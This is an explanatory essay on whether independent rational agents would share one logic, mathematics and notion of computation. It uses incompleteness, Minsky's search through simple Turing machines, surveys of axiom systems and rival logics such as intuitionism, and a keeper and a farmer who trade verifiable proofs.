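# Would Rational Agents Share One Optimal System of Logic, Mathematics and Code?

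## What is being claimed?

People who think about mathematics, extraterrestrials or artificial minds have often supposed that all capable reasoners would end up with the same logic and mathematics. A stronger version of the idea holds that there is one best formal system for logic, mathematics and computer programs, that capable reasoners of any origin would arrive at it, and that they could use it to send each other proofs that either side can check. This would give strangers a firmer basis for agreement than trust.

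Suppose two agents have no common ancestor, teacher or designer. One controls a reservoir and the other farms the land below it. The reservoir's keeper offers to release water on a fixed schedule in return for part of the crop, and hands over the program that will operate the gates. The farmer wants to know that the program never opens both gates at once, because that would flood the fields. No court has authority over them, and neither can look up the other's reputation. Watching the program for a month would show only that it worked safely for that month, whereas a proof would cover every case in advance. They need a kind of proof that both can accept. The farmer must be able to read it, agree that each step follows, believe its assumptions and finish checking it before the season is over.

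### What a proof is made of

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings count as statements or programs. For example, in a language with the symbols 0, S (for "the number after"), + and =, the string S0 + S0 = SS0 is a statement that one plus one is two, while + = 0S is not a statement. A logic is a set of rules for which conclusions follow from which premises, whatever the subject. For example, we can infer "the lower gate is shut" from "if the upper gate is open, the lower gate is shut" and "the upper gate is open", and the same rule works for statements about numbers or planets.

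An axiom is a statement that a reasoner assumes without proof. Two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that can be derived from them in a given logic, and a proof is a written derivation. For example, we can prove that one plus one is two, written S0 + S0 = SS0, in two steps. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first lets us replace S0 + 0 with S0, which gives SS0. Checking this proof doesn't require understanding numbers. A proof checker is a program that compares each line of a proof with the axioms and rules, then accepts or rejects the proof. The procedure it carries out is a proof system.

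The two theories that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA, the standard theory of the counting numbers, contains the two axioms above and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it is more than enough to derive all ordinary mathematics.

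A program is a list of instructions that a machine can follow. For example, a program might try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, which is 6 (1 + 2 + 3). Logicians call the statement that some computation eventually finishes a Σ₁ sentence. Anybody can confirm a true Σ₁ sentence by running the computation for long enough, but running it can't show that a false one is false, because the computation never finishes. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program given its description. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory.

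### What no theory can prove

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, limit what any theory can do for the keeper and the farmer. They apply to theories that are consistent (they never prove a contradiction), have axioms a machine can recognise, and contain a modest amount of arithmetic. The first theorem is that every such theory has some statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute.

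Programs give one way to see why. Suppose that a theory proved only true statements about which programs stop, and settled every question of that kind. A machine could then find out whether any given program stops, by listing the theory's proofs one after another until it reached the one that settled the case. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can do this for all programs, so the theory must leave some case open. (The general proof needs only consistency, not truth.)

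The second theorem is that no such theory T proves Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T is consistent, it does not prove G, and the reasoning for this can be carried out in T. So T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

A truth that one theory cannot prove can be proved in a larger theory that adds it as an axiom, but the larger theory, if it is still consistent, has gaps of its own. The theorems also do not apply to every theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exceptions, including the arithmetic of addition without multiplication and Euclidean geometry in its elementary form. Agents who bargained only over sums could have a theory that can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Once they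 also need multiplication, the farmer can no longer ask for a proof within the common theory that it is safe to rely on, although an inconsistent theory would contain such a proof because it proves everything.

### Four claims

The idea of a universal formal system bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Independent reasoners accept the same truths.
2. Their languages are the same, or one can translate between them.
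3. One system is optimal.
4. Sharing such a system lets them coordinate.

If reasoners who did not copy each other arrived at the same system, or at systems that can be translated into one another, that convergence would be evidence for common truths. Communities without contact might have found the same theorems, or it might turn out, as Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued, that any broad search through simple ideas finds arithmetic early. A capable reasoner that understood our arithmetic, made no mistakes and still rejected part of it would be strong evidence against common truths. So would a question on which two reasoners could disagree indefinitely without either contradicting itself, and incompleteness guarantees such questions for any one theory. If a theory T neither proves nor refutes a statement A, then T remains consistent whether we add A or its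 denial. Whether one of the two reasoners must then be wrong depends on what A is about.

Agents could accept the same truths and fail to recognise them in each other's notation. The claim about languages would gain support from a translation, a mechanical rule that turns the statements and proofs of one system into those of another. Logicians have an exact version for theories: one theory is interpretable in another if the second can define the first's basic concepts in such a way that every theorem of the first becomes a theorem of the second. The theory of computation offers an encouraging precedent. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing independently came up with different definitions of what a machine can compute, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent, although all three were logicians working in the same decade and so had much in common. A statement that the other language cannot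 match would count against the claim, as would a translation that preserves the theorems but not what they are about. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a small theory of ancestors can be interpreted in arithmetic, even though ancestors are not numbers. The agents also have to find the translation, a problem that Hans Freudenthal took on in 1960 with Lincos, a language for radio messages to recipients who share nothing with the sender.

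A system is "optimal" if it is as good as every rival on a given measure, up to a stated allowance such as a constant factor or a polynomial. If the measure is how many truths a system proves, the second incompleteness theorem rules out an optimal system. If the theorems of a theory T are true, then so are those of T with Con(T) added, and the larger theory proves more. Defenders of a best system therefore need another measure, such as the length of proofs or the running time of programs, and a theorem that their system is never worse than a rival by more than the allowance. A proof that every system has a rival that beats it by more than the allowance would refute the claim. Several systems might also tie for best, in which case optimality would give the agents no reason to pick the same one.

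Agents coordinate when they choose actions that fit together and that each of them prefers to failing to agree. The claim about coordination is supported by any worked-out case in which agents use proofs to reach an agreement they could not reach otherwise. Logicians have built such cases with programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will too. The claim is weakened if agents who understand each other perfectly still fail to coordinate. For example, the keeper and the farmer might both prove that giving up a tenth of the crop is better than having no deal, and that giving up a fifth is too, but argue indefinitely over which to choose. Or the farmer might have a correct proof about a program that the keeper never installs.

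### Leibniz and Hilbert

The hope that a good notation could settle quarrels is at least three centuries old. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) planned a system of signs that would stand directly for ideas and could be used to calculate, which he called a universal characteristic. *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012), the English version of Couturat's French study of 1901, reconstructs the plan from Leibniz's letters and drafts. Leibniz thought that hieroglyphs and chemists' symbols only represent things, while numerals and algebraic signs also let people reason, and he wanted signs of the second kind for metaphysics and ethics too. He saw arithmetic and algebra as only samples of such a system. Each sign had to be put together in the same way as the idea it stood for. He admired binary numerals for this reason, because they let people calculate that 3 × 3 = 9, whereas users of decimals have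 to take the multiplication table as given.

Leibniz thought that with such signs, every fallacy would show up as a mistake in calculation. In a passage that Today in Science History reprints from Robert Latta's 1898 edition, he wrote that two philosophers would have no more need to dispute than two accountants. They would sit down, call in a friend if they liked, and say "Let us calculate."

Leibniz never finished the characteristic, and probably no one could have. The philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg objected in 1856 that properties combine in a concept in more complicated ways than Leibniz's operations can express. Gottlob Frege nonetheless presented his *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, a founding work of modern logic, as a first step towards Leibniz's goal. Ernst Schröder replied that Frege had produced something closer to a mere calculus, and that George Boole had already produced one. The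 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century Logic* traces the exchange. Both men took Leibniz as their model but backed different systems, which counts against the expectation that a common ideal will produce a common notation.

David Hilbert's programme of 1921 kept the calculation with signs but dropped the metaphysics. Hilbert wanted to write all of classical mathematics as an axiomatic system and then prove that system consistent by "finitary" means, that is, by reasoning only about concrete signs that one can survey completely. For example, one can see that putting 11 in front of 111 gives the same row of strokes as putting 111 in front of 11, without any theory of infinite sets. He held that a grasp of such signs is a precondition of all scientific thinking and communication, which makes finitary reasoning a natural candidate for what strangers have in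 common. How much finitary reasoning includes is still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, William Tait equates it with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA, while Charles Parsons considers that too generous and Georg Kreisel's analysis includes all of PA.

Hilbert's programme depended on a consistency proof. L.E.J. Brouwer, who led the rival intuitionist school, remarked in 1927 that without one nothing had been secured, and Mathematics Today's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026) agrees that he was correct on Hilbert's own terms. In 1928 Hilbert announced that his collaborators had established the consistency of number theory. Two years later Gödel presented his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, derived the second theorem from it and wrote to Gödel,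 who already had it. Logicians could formalise the finitary methods then in use inside the systems that Hilbert wanted to vindicate. Any such finitary proof that a system T was consistent could therefore have been turned into a proof of Con(T) within T, which the second theorem rules out.

Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. Zach's *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) describes how consistency proofs let the infinite back in "through a back door" after Hilbert had tried to remove it. His earlier survey, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (2005), credits the programme with many partial successes, although nobody can carry it out as Hilbert first conceived it. The keeper and the farmer can use the part that worked, writing their mathematics so that a machine checks every step, but they need another source of confidence in the axioms.

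### Optimists and objectors

In *Alien Truth* (2022), the programmer and essayist Paul Graham writes that intelligent beings elsewhere would share our mathematical truths "because they're true by definition". He expects them to share our physics too, and probably Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The mathematician Paul Erdős used to say that an especially good proof was in God's book, which Graham takes to imply that anyone would recognise its quality. Graham admits that he is guessing, and his purpose is to give philosophers something to aim at. Whoever adopts our definitions and logic gets our theorems, but that leaves open whether other intelligent beings would adopt those definitions and that logic.

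In the preprint *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), Andréa Morris, a science journalist and graduate student, proposes that humans should negotiate with advanced artificial intelligence because they will not be able to control it. She argues that such a system may exceed us in speed and memory, but it "can't make 2+2=5", so the rules of avoiding contradiction and preserving truth provide "a common language to mediate negotiation with any advanced intelligence." She also claims that anyone who understands logic must accept that it is compulsory, and that an instrumentally rational superintelligence (one good at choosing means to its ends) could not be indifferent to a valid reason to negotiate.

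Morris calls the framework speculative, and her argument moves from common truths to coordination with very few steps in between. Her evidence that rationality is universal includes bees that discriminate between numbers and slime moulds that find efficient paths. A mathematician can describe this behaviour, but that does not show that bees or slime moulds accept a rule of inference. A valid argument also binds only those who accept its premises, and an argument that negotiation is worthwhile needs a premise about what the other side wants. Morris partly allows for this when she asks negotiators to look for goals on which both sides depend, but they cannot tell from logic alone whether such goals exist.

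Even a tighter argument would have to meet two objections. The first is that logic and mathematics depend on culture. People in particular places decided what was worth counting, which notation to use and what to accept as a proof, and passed these decisions on through schools. Agreement among mathematicians might then reflect their shared training more than what rationality requires, and a reasoner from elsewhere might find our system correct but pointless, or never discover it.

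The other claim is that formal symbols depend on empirical grounding, some contact with the world that fixes what they refer to. Hermann Weyl raised a related worry in 1925, when he described Hilbert as replacing mathematics with a meaningless game of formulas. The problem is practical for the farmer, whose proof about the gates ends in a line of symbols, one of which stands for the upper gate. A checker can confirm that the line follows from the axioms, but not that the symbol stands for that gate or that the gate exists.

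## Would independent reasoners find the same arithmetic?

The keeper and the farmer have never met, so if they have the same arithmetic, it must be because different searches for useful ideas lead to it. Minsky argued roughly this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He thought we could talk to beings from another planet if they were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He gave two reasons, which he called economics and sparseness.

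### Minsky's search through simple machines

The economics premise is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and therefore needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. In Minsky's example, the features of a scene with 50 features can combine in about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) ways, so a creature that stored whole scenes would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. If it divided scenes into objects, it could use what it learned about one river when it came to another.

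Sparseness is the claim that when two simple processes produce similar results, the results tend to be identical. This is because there are few short sets of rules. For example, 4,096 programs that start from the same input can produce at most 4,096 different rows of 100 black and white squares, while there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rows (about 10³⁰). Changing a few squares at random in a row that one program produces will almost never give a row that another of the programs produces. Minsky inferred that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or far more complicated. If he is right, a mind that tries simple ideas first would reach arithmetic long before it reached anything similar.

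His evidence was an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules. For each symbol the head might read and each state the machine might be in, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand machines, starting with the simplest. Some stopped at once, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. Every one of the few that did anything interesting made a string of symbols longer by one, and then did it again. Four rules are enough for this:

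- When looking for the end of the string, step right on a 1.
- On reaching a blank, write a 1, step left and start going back.
- When going back, step left on a 1.
- On reaching a blank, step right and look for the end again.

Each lap adds a 1, so the machine counts. Minsky expected machines that count in a similar but different way to appear only much later in the list, and to be too complicated for any brain to discover first.

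There are 8⁴, or 4,096, machines with two states and two symbols, because each of the four combinations of state and symbol can have any of eight instructions. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, writes in *A New Kind of Science* that Minsky and others studied all of them in about 1961, which is probably the search that Minsky describes. Wolfram studied the same machines and found 17 that add 1 to a number written in binary, but he also found that the 4,096 machines compute 351 different functions in total. Simple machines can therefore do more than count, though many of the other 350 functions may be as uninteresting as erasing the input. Whether the counters were the only interesting machines depends on what one finds interesting and on how one reads the tape.

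The search does support the weaker claim that counting appears among the simplest machines. It appears even in machines too simple for general-purpose computing, since Wolfram reports that none of the 4,096 machines is universal. But 4,096 is a small sample compared with the 2,985,984 that Wolfram counts for machines with three states.

Minsky also cites AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that rediscovered many principles of arithmetic. This is weaker evidence because Lenat gave the program its starting concepts and rules of thumb about which ideas to pursue.

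### Can arithmetic bend?

Minsky's other argument for sparseness is that we can't change arithmetic just a little. Suppose we leave out the number 4, so that 5 comes right after 3. Then 2 + 2, the number two places after 2, is 5. That makes 5 an even number, along with 7 and 9, and 5 + 5 is 9. Once we have adjusted all the larger numbers too, we have the old arithmetic with new names, in which "5" means four and "6" means five.

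Or suppose we keep all the numbers but make 139 equal to 145. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so the numbers go round in a circle of six and 4 + 5 is 3. We use a circle of twelve for hours and a circle of seven for days of the week, so Minsky isn't quite right that such systems are useless for keeping track of real things, but nobody could count a large flock of sheep this way.

But the step to 0 = 6 needs subtraction. A reasoner who only added and multiplied could accept that 139 = 145 without having to accept that 0 = 6. Its numbers would behave like ours up to 138, then run from 139 to 144 and back to 139, and its sums and products would never conflict. PA excludes this system with an axiom that different numbers have different successors, which 138 and 144 would violate because 139 follows both. Someone who never had more than 138 things to count would have no practical reason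 to adopt that axiom. They might still prefer it for simplicity, since the rival system needs two arbitrary numbers in its definition. This fits Minsky's view that the alternatives to arithmetic are more complicated, but it also shows that they aren't always useless.

There is also a gap between counting and PA. Addition is repeated counting and multiplication is repeated addition, so a mind that can repeat an operation will probably get as far as multiplication. But PA also includes induction, a principle about all numbers at once, and nothing in Minsky's search corresponds to it.

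Minsky called his arguments very weak. He expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways, and he warned that introspection is a poor guide to which of our ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes complicated machinery in the brain. He hoped that sparseness would cover utility and simple programs, which would be enough to discuss trade. He also conceded that his arguments might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival and controlling their surroundings.

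Wolfram's doubts concern the economics premise. In *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?*, Wolfram (2021) points out that counting requires separate, fairly permanent things that one regards as being of the same kind. Somebody who knows each of their dogs by name and character may have no reason to group them as "dogs", and it isn't clear where one cloud or gust of wind ends and the next begins. A world could follow exact laws and still never produce repeated objects, because with some rules the only way to find out what happens is to run every step. Wolfram thinks that even such worlds contain pockets of regularity where numbers are useful, but he suspects that numbers appear in physics only for observers like us.

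His suspicion rests partly on his own speculative model of physics, in which the universe is a network that keeps rewriting itself, but the point about dogs and clouds doesn't depend on that model. That point matters less for agents who are in a position to bargain, because a farmer who can't tell one release of water from the next can't agree to a schedule.

History also affects which mathematics people explore. In an interview, *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016), Wolfram gives the example of binary numbers, which look basic to us but would probably have meant nothing to François Viète, the sixteenth-century pioneer of algebra. But Viète could have learned binary in an afternoon, and his old sums would still have been correct. Independent reasoners might likewise have different interests and notations and still accept the same truths.

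### One notion of computation

The definitions of computation that Church, Gödel and Turing gave in the 1930s are separate evidence, because they are equivalent despite looking nothing alike. Church's lambda calculus has only functions and substitution. In it, the number 2 means applying a function twice and 3 means applying it three times, so one adds 2 and 3 by applying the function three times and then twice more. Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used equations to define what logicians now call the recursive functions. For example, double(0) = 0 and double(n + 1) = double(n) + 2 let us replace double(2) with double(1) + 2, then with double(0) + 2 + 2, and then with 4. Turing described a machine with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

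We prove the three definitions equivalent by showing that each can simulate the others. A Turing machine can carry out the substitutions of lambda calculus one symbol at a time. In the other direction, we can code a machine's state, tape and head position as a single number. Each step of the machine then becomes simple arithmetic on that number, which both equations and lambda calculus can express and repeat until the machine stops. Logicians took the agreement as evidence for the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that these definitions cover everything that anyone could calculate by following fixed rules. The thesis has no ordinary mathematical proof, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea.

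In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, Gödel remarked that computability was special because it did not depend on the choice of formalism. Provability does, since ZFC proves Con(PA) and PA does not. But ZFC doesn't let us compute any function we couldn't already compute. Suppose that for every number n, ZFC proves what value a function f has at n. An ordinary program can then find f(n) by listing ZFC's proofs until it reaches one that ends with "f(n) =" and a number. The same is true of any consistent theory whose proofs a machine can check. A reasoner with stronger axioms than ours might know more about which programs stop, but it would have the same programs we do.

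How relevant this is to independent reasoners depends on how independently the inventors worked, and they shared more than a profession. Gödel presented his definition in 1934 in lectures at Princeton, where Church taught, and two of Church's students took the notes. Turing came up with his machines in Cambridge without knowing of Church's work, but both were trying to answer Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements follow from the rules of logic. Turing had heard about the question in Max Newman's lectures.

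Petricek (2018) raises this objection about a related coincidence in *Would aliens understand lambda calculus*. Programs in a typed version of lambda calculus correspond to proofs in logic, so a function from A to B matches a proof that A implies B. Both also correspond to structures in category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical objects and the maps between them. Some computer scientists conclude that people discovered lambda calculus but merely invented most programming languages. Petricek replies that modern logic and lambda calculus both grew out of attempts to answer Hilbert, and that the correspondence holds only between carefully chosen versions of the three theories.

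Shared training explains why these people were looking for the same thing in the same decade, but it doesn't explain why their definitions agreed exactly. Hilbert's circle had earlier worked with a narrower class of functions, the primitive recursive ones, and in 1928 his student Wilhelm Ackermann published a computable function outside that class. So people with the same training can produce definitions that don't match.

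Systems that nobody designed for computing are better evidence. Rule 110 is one of 256 rules for updating a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. It turned out to be universal. A Turing machine with two states and five colours can imitate Rule 110, so Wolfram concludes that this machine is universal too.

Petricek also objects on psychological grounds. He follows the cognitive scientists George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who think people construct abstract mathematics from metaphors based on bodily experience. He suggests that lambda calculus depends on experience of containers (if a stone is in a glass and the glass is in a jug, the stone is in the jug) and of direction, since its basic step "reduces" an expression. He then describes fictional aliens who lack these experiences. The heptapods in the film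 *Arrival* have a circular language and might understand only reversible computations. The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* is the only being it knows and might have only the number one. A swarm living in the gas of a chaotic planet might have no notion of inside and outside.

Petricek offers this as a sketch, and the cases are weaker than they look. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a reversible machine can carry out any computation if it keeps a record of its steps, so the heptapods could still compute anything we can. The ocean could count its waves, and the members of a swarm could count each other. More generally, explaining how humans come to understand an idea doesn't show that it can't be reached another way.

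### Axiom systems that nobody has studied

If sparseness applied to axioms as well as machines, the familiar theories should appear near the start of a list of axiom systems ordered by size, with few others around them. Wolfram searched such a list for logic in 2000. Using only the operation NAND, which means "not both", he looked for the shortest equation that implies all of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" in which every statement is true or false. He recounts in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* that no equation with five or fewer NANDs worked. Of the 288,684 with six, two did, and one of them is ((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r. He estimates that logic is about the hundred-thousandth system on the list, and concludes that for now it looks more like a human invention than a discovery.

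Jonathan Gorard, working with Wolfram, made a larger survey in 2017. He listed axiom systems and used an automated theorem prover to find what followed from each. Most led to little of interest. By his account, group theory (an abstract theory of reversible operations such as rotations) appeared near number 30,000, Boolean logic near 50,000, topology near 200,000 and set theory near 800,000. The two figures for logic differ by a factor of two, so a theory's position depends a good deal on how one draws up the list.

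Gorard also reported thousands of "alien" systems that seemed as rich as topology or set theory and matched nothing humans had studied. He spent about six months on them, working out which lemmas the proofs relied on most and learning to manipulate the rules, but he never saw what questions these theories might answer, and he gave up.

At least one of the alien systems is empty. Gorard published an example, which consists of three equations about an operation written here as a dot:

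- (u·v)·(v·u) = v
- (u·v)·v = v·(v·u)
- (u·(v·w))·w = v·(u·(w·u))

A reader gave these to another automated prover, which derived in less than a tenth of a second that all elements are equal. Any such theory is consistent, because a world with one element satisfies it, but it describes only that element.

The simplest case of such a collapse comes from the law x = y·z, where x, y and z can be any elements. For any a, b and c, the law gives a = c·c and b = c·c, so a = b.

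The collapse in Gorard's example is harder to see. The prover derived u·(u·v) = v·(v·u) from the first two axioms and, using the third as well, u·(u·v) = v·u. Swapping the letters in the second equation gives v·(v·u) = u·v, so u·v = v·u, and order never matters. The first axiom gives (u·v)·(v·u) = v and, with the letters swapped, (v·u)·(u·v) = u. Since order never matters, the left sides are equal, so u = v.

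Each axiom can hold on its own in a system with more than one element, but together they force all elements to be equal. Ordinary addition satisfies u·v = v·u. The first axiom holds for the whole numbers from 0 to 4 if u·v is the remainder when we divide 2u + 4v by 5.

This probably explains why Gorard could make no sense of that system, but one collapsed example doesn't show that thousands of others are empty too. To guess how many are, we need a list in which every entry has been checked. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) provide one in *The Equational Theories Project*. They took all 4,694 laws that use a single operation at most four times and determined whether each law implies each of the others, which required about 22 million answers. They proved roughly 600,000 of these in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. The rest follow by simple rules, for example that if A implies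 B and B implies C, then A implies C.

In total, 1,496 of the laws (32%) force all elements to be equal. Some are easy to spot, because any law with x alone on one side and no x on the other collapses for the same reason as x = y·z. Others are much harder to spot, such as x = (y·x)·((x·z)·z). Mathematicians had needed computers to find proofs that it collapses, and the project had to rework one of those proofs before people could read it.

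Gorard's alien systems may well have a higher rate of collapse. Extra axioms can cause a collapse but can never undo one, and his example had three. A search for systems with many theorems will also tend to pick out collapsed ones if it has no way to detect them, because every equation is a theorem in a collapsed system. Wolfram's *Axiom Systems in the Wild*, for instance, charts which small axiom systems prove which small theorems, and the rows for systems like a = b are completely full.

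Even so, 3,198 of the 4,694 laws do not collapse, and they fall into 1,414 groups of equivalent laws. On average, a law that doesn't collapse implies only about 8% of the list. About 37% of all possible implications are true, but six out of seven of those start from a collapsed law, which implies every law. Some of the laws that don't collapse were already known, such as x = y·(z·(x·(y·z))), which Alfred Tarski showed is enough to characterise subtraction (the right side equals x when each dot is a minus sign), while others were new to the project.

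So sparseness holds much less well for axioms than Minsky thought it did for machines. Short laws lead to more than a thousand different theories, and Wolfram found nothing "obviously special" in his survey about the ones humans have studied.

Two reasoners who start from different laws are studying different subjects, not proposing rival arithmetics, and each can check the other's work. Garrett Birkhoff proved that law A implies law B exactly when we can turn one side of B into the other by a finite number of substitutions that A allows. This makes "A implies B" a Σ₁ sentence, so anyone can confirm a true implication by searching for long enough. Reasoners who independently surveyed the same 4,694 laws without making mistakes could not reach conflicting answers about which laws imply which, even if they disagreed about which were worth studying further.

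### Do all roads lead to the integers?

The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that the choice of starting point hardly matters, because a reasoner who studies almost any piece of mathematics will need the same auxiliary ideas. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, he imagines giving a reasoner the rules of Boolean logic, with only "not" and "or" as basic symbols, and asking for a list of all theorems up to a certain length.

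At first the reasoner would apply the rules blindly. Then it would notice that certain combinations recur and abbreviate them to save effort, which would give it "and" and "implies". After a while it would probably discover truth tables, which let it test any formula mechanically by trying every combination of true and false. For formulas such as "not not not not not p", it would find it handy to count the "nots", because an even number cancels out and an odd number leaves one. Tegmark concludes that "all roads lead to the integers", and to other basic structures such as groups and vector spaces.

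One example in the Equational Theories Project is the law x = (y·x)·(x·z), which defines structures called central groupoids. Every finite central groupoid has a square number of elements, although these structures have no obvious connection with numbers. Bolan and colleagues found a broader family whose finite members always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, but they have no proof. Someone who discovered these structures before learning arithmetic would need multiplication to describe their sizes.

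Tegmark goes further and doubts that humans have overlooked any structures as basic as the ones we know. He points out that many attempts to invent new ones fail. For example, there are infinitely many finite fields, which are finite systems in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If we also require a third operation that fits together with addition and multiplication in the same way, then apart from one trivial case there is only one finite system for each prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1. If we require a fourth, there are none.

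He is right about overlooked structures if "basic" means having short axioms, since the project found some that had gone unnoticed. But if it means recurring in the study of other things, the integers are a much better candidate than any of the new structures. The second sense is the one that matters for agents who want to know what they are likely to have in common.

Tegmark's thought experiment also starts with a reasoner who already has a formal system and wants a list of its theorems. Wolfram's dog owner might never reach that point. The abbreviations and truth tables come from the system that Tegmark supplied. In Boolean logic, "p or not p" is a theorem, and a table with only "true" and "false" entries is enough to test every formula. A reasoner whose rules did not imply "p or not p" would still find it useful to count symbols, but the true/false table would give it wrong answers.

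## Must rational agents use the same logic?

True/false tables belong to classical logic, which almost all mathematicians use. One of its theorems is "P or not P", the law of excluded middle. Brouwer and the intuitionists who followed him do not accept it as a general law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* succinctly describes their logic as classical logic without excluded middle, so every intuitionistic proof is also a classical one. If the keeper uses classical logic and the farmer uses intuitionistic logic, the keeper will accept all of the farmer's proofs, but the farmer will reject some of the keeper's.

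### A proof without an example

The keeper might claim that an irrational number (one that is not a fraction of whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can give a rational number. Let r be √2 raised to the power √2. √2 is irrational, and r is either rational or irrational. If r is rational, it is already an example. If r is irrational, then r raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals √2 raised to the power 2, which is 2. So an example exists in either case.

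The farmer objects that the proof doesn't show which pair works. For an intuitionist, a proof of "A or B" must provide a proof of A or a proof of B, and the keeper has assumed "r is rational or it is not" without proving either half. The farmer can still accept the claim itself, because there is an example that both sides accept. √2 raised to the power log₂ 9 is exactly 3, and √2 and log₂ 9 are both irrational.

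Brouwer argued in 1908 that people had learned excluded middle from finite cases and then extended it to infinite ones without justification. We can find out whether any of ten gates is open by checking all ten. But nobody has proved or disproved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), and no known method is sure to settle the question. An intuitionist therefore won't assert that there either are or aren't infinitely many. Brouwer thought that accepting excluded middle in general meant assuming that every mathematical problem has a solution.

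Intuitionists don't claim that "P or not P" is ever false, because that claim leads to a contradiction. If "P or not P" were false, P could not hold, since "P or not P" follows from P. But then "not P" would hold, and "P or not P" follows from that too. So intuitionists accept "not not (P or not P)", but they reject the general step from "not not A" to A.

In return for their caution, intuitionists get a mechanical way to turn any of their proofs that something exists into an example. If the farmer received an intuitionistic proof that some setting of the gates keeps the fields dry, the farmer could extract the setting from the proof.

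There are also infinitely many logics between intuitionistic and classical logic, and others that differ from both. Relevant logicians reject the rule that everything follows from a contradiction, which classical and intuitionistic logicians accept. Suppose the keeper's records contain one entry that the upper gate was open on Monday and another that it was not. The first entry implies that the gate was open or the farmer owes the whole harvest. According to the second, the gate was not open, so the farmer owes the whole harvest. Relevant logicians reject the last step, from "A or B" and "not A" to B, because both premises can hold in contradictory records when B does not.

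In 1936 Birkhoff and von Neumann proposed quantum logic, which drops the law of distribution. This law lets us infer "(A and B) or (A and C)" from "A and (B or C)". Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, up or down. Let A be "the spin is up along the horizontal", B "the spin is up along the vertical" and C "the spin is down along the vertical". In quantum logic "B or C" is always true. But no state of an electron guarantees both A and B, or both A and C, so "A and B" and "A and C" are always false. If an electron is prepared with its spin up along the horizontal, "A and (B or C)" is therefore true and "(A and B) or (A and C)" is false.

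### Is one of these logics correct?

Logical monists hold that exactly one logic is correct. Clarke-Doane, in *What is Logical Monism?*, calls this the default position in philosophy, although he doubts that it states a fact with any consequences for metaphysics or method. Monists can argue that an argument is valid only if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are, with no cases left out. But the more cases we admit, the fewer rules hold in all of them. JC Beall and Greg Restall, who defend pluralism, suspect that only "A, therefore A" would be left. Everyone could accept such a logic, but no one could learn anything from its proofs.

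Graham Priest replies that more would survive. For example, whenever "A and B" holds, A holds too, because of what "and" means. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism* points out, logicians commonly say that their own rules hold because of what the words mean, and their opponents deny it.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, argued for tolerance in logic. He wrote in 1934 that everyone was "at liberty to build his own logic", provided they stated its rules clearly. He thought the rules give words such as "or" and "not" their meanings, so there is no prior meaning that the rules could get wrong. On this view, the keeper and the farmer speak different languages, and choosing between those languages is a practical matter.

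This liberty must have some limit. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules: from A we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we may infer B. Anyone who adopts the word can prove any statement from any other. Paul Boghossian objects that snow was either white or not white before anyone decided what those words meant. The farmer can agree with him about snow, which we can look at, and still have doubts about twin primes. It also isn't clear that the keeper and the farmer mean different things by "or", because Gentzen wrote the same rules for "and", "or" and "not" in both logics. His systems differ in whether a line of a proof may list several alternative conclusions or only one.

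On Beall and Restall's view, rational agents need not use the same logic. They argue that the word "case" in the definition of validity can mean several things. If cases are complete possible worlds, excluded middle holds in all of them. If cases can be incomplete, as when a statement is not yet proved or refuted, we get intuitionistic logic, and if they can be inconsistent, we get relevant logic. Logicians who seemed to contradict each other can therefore all be right.

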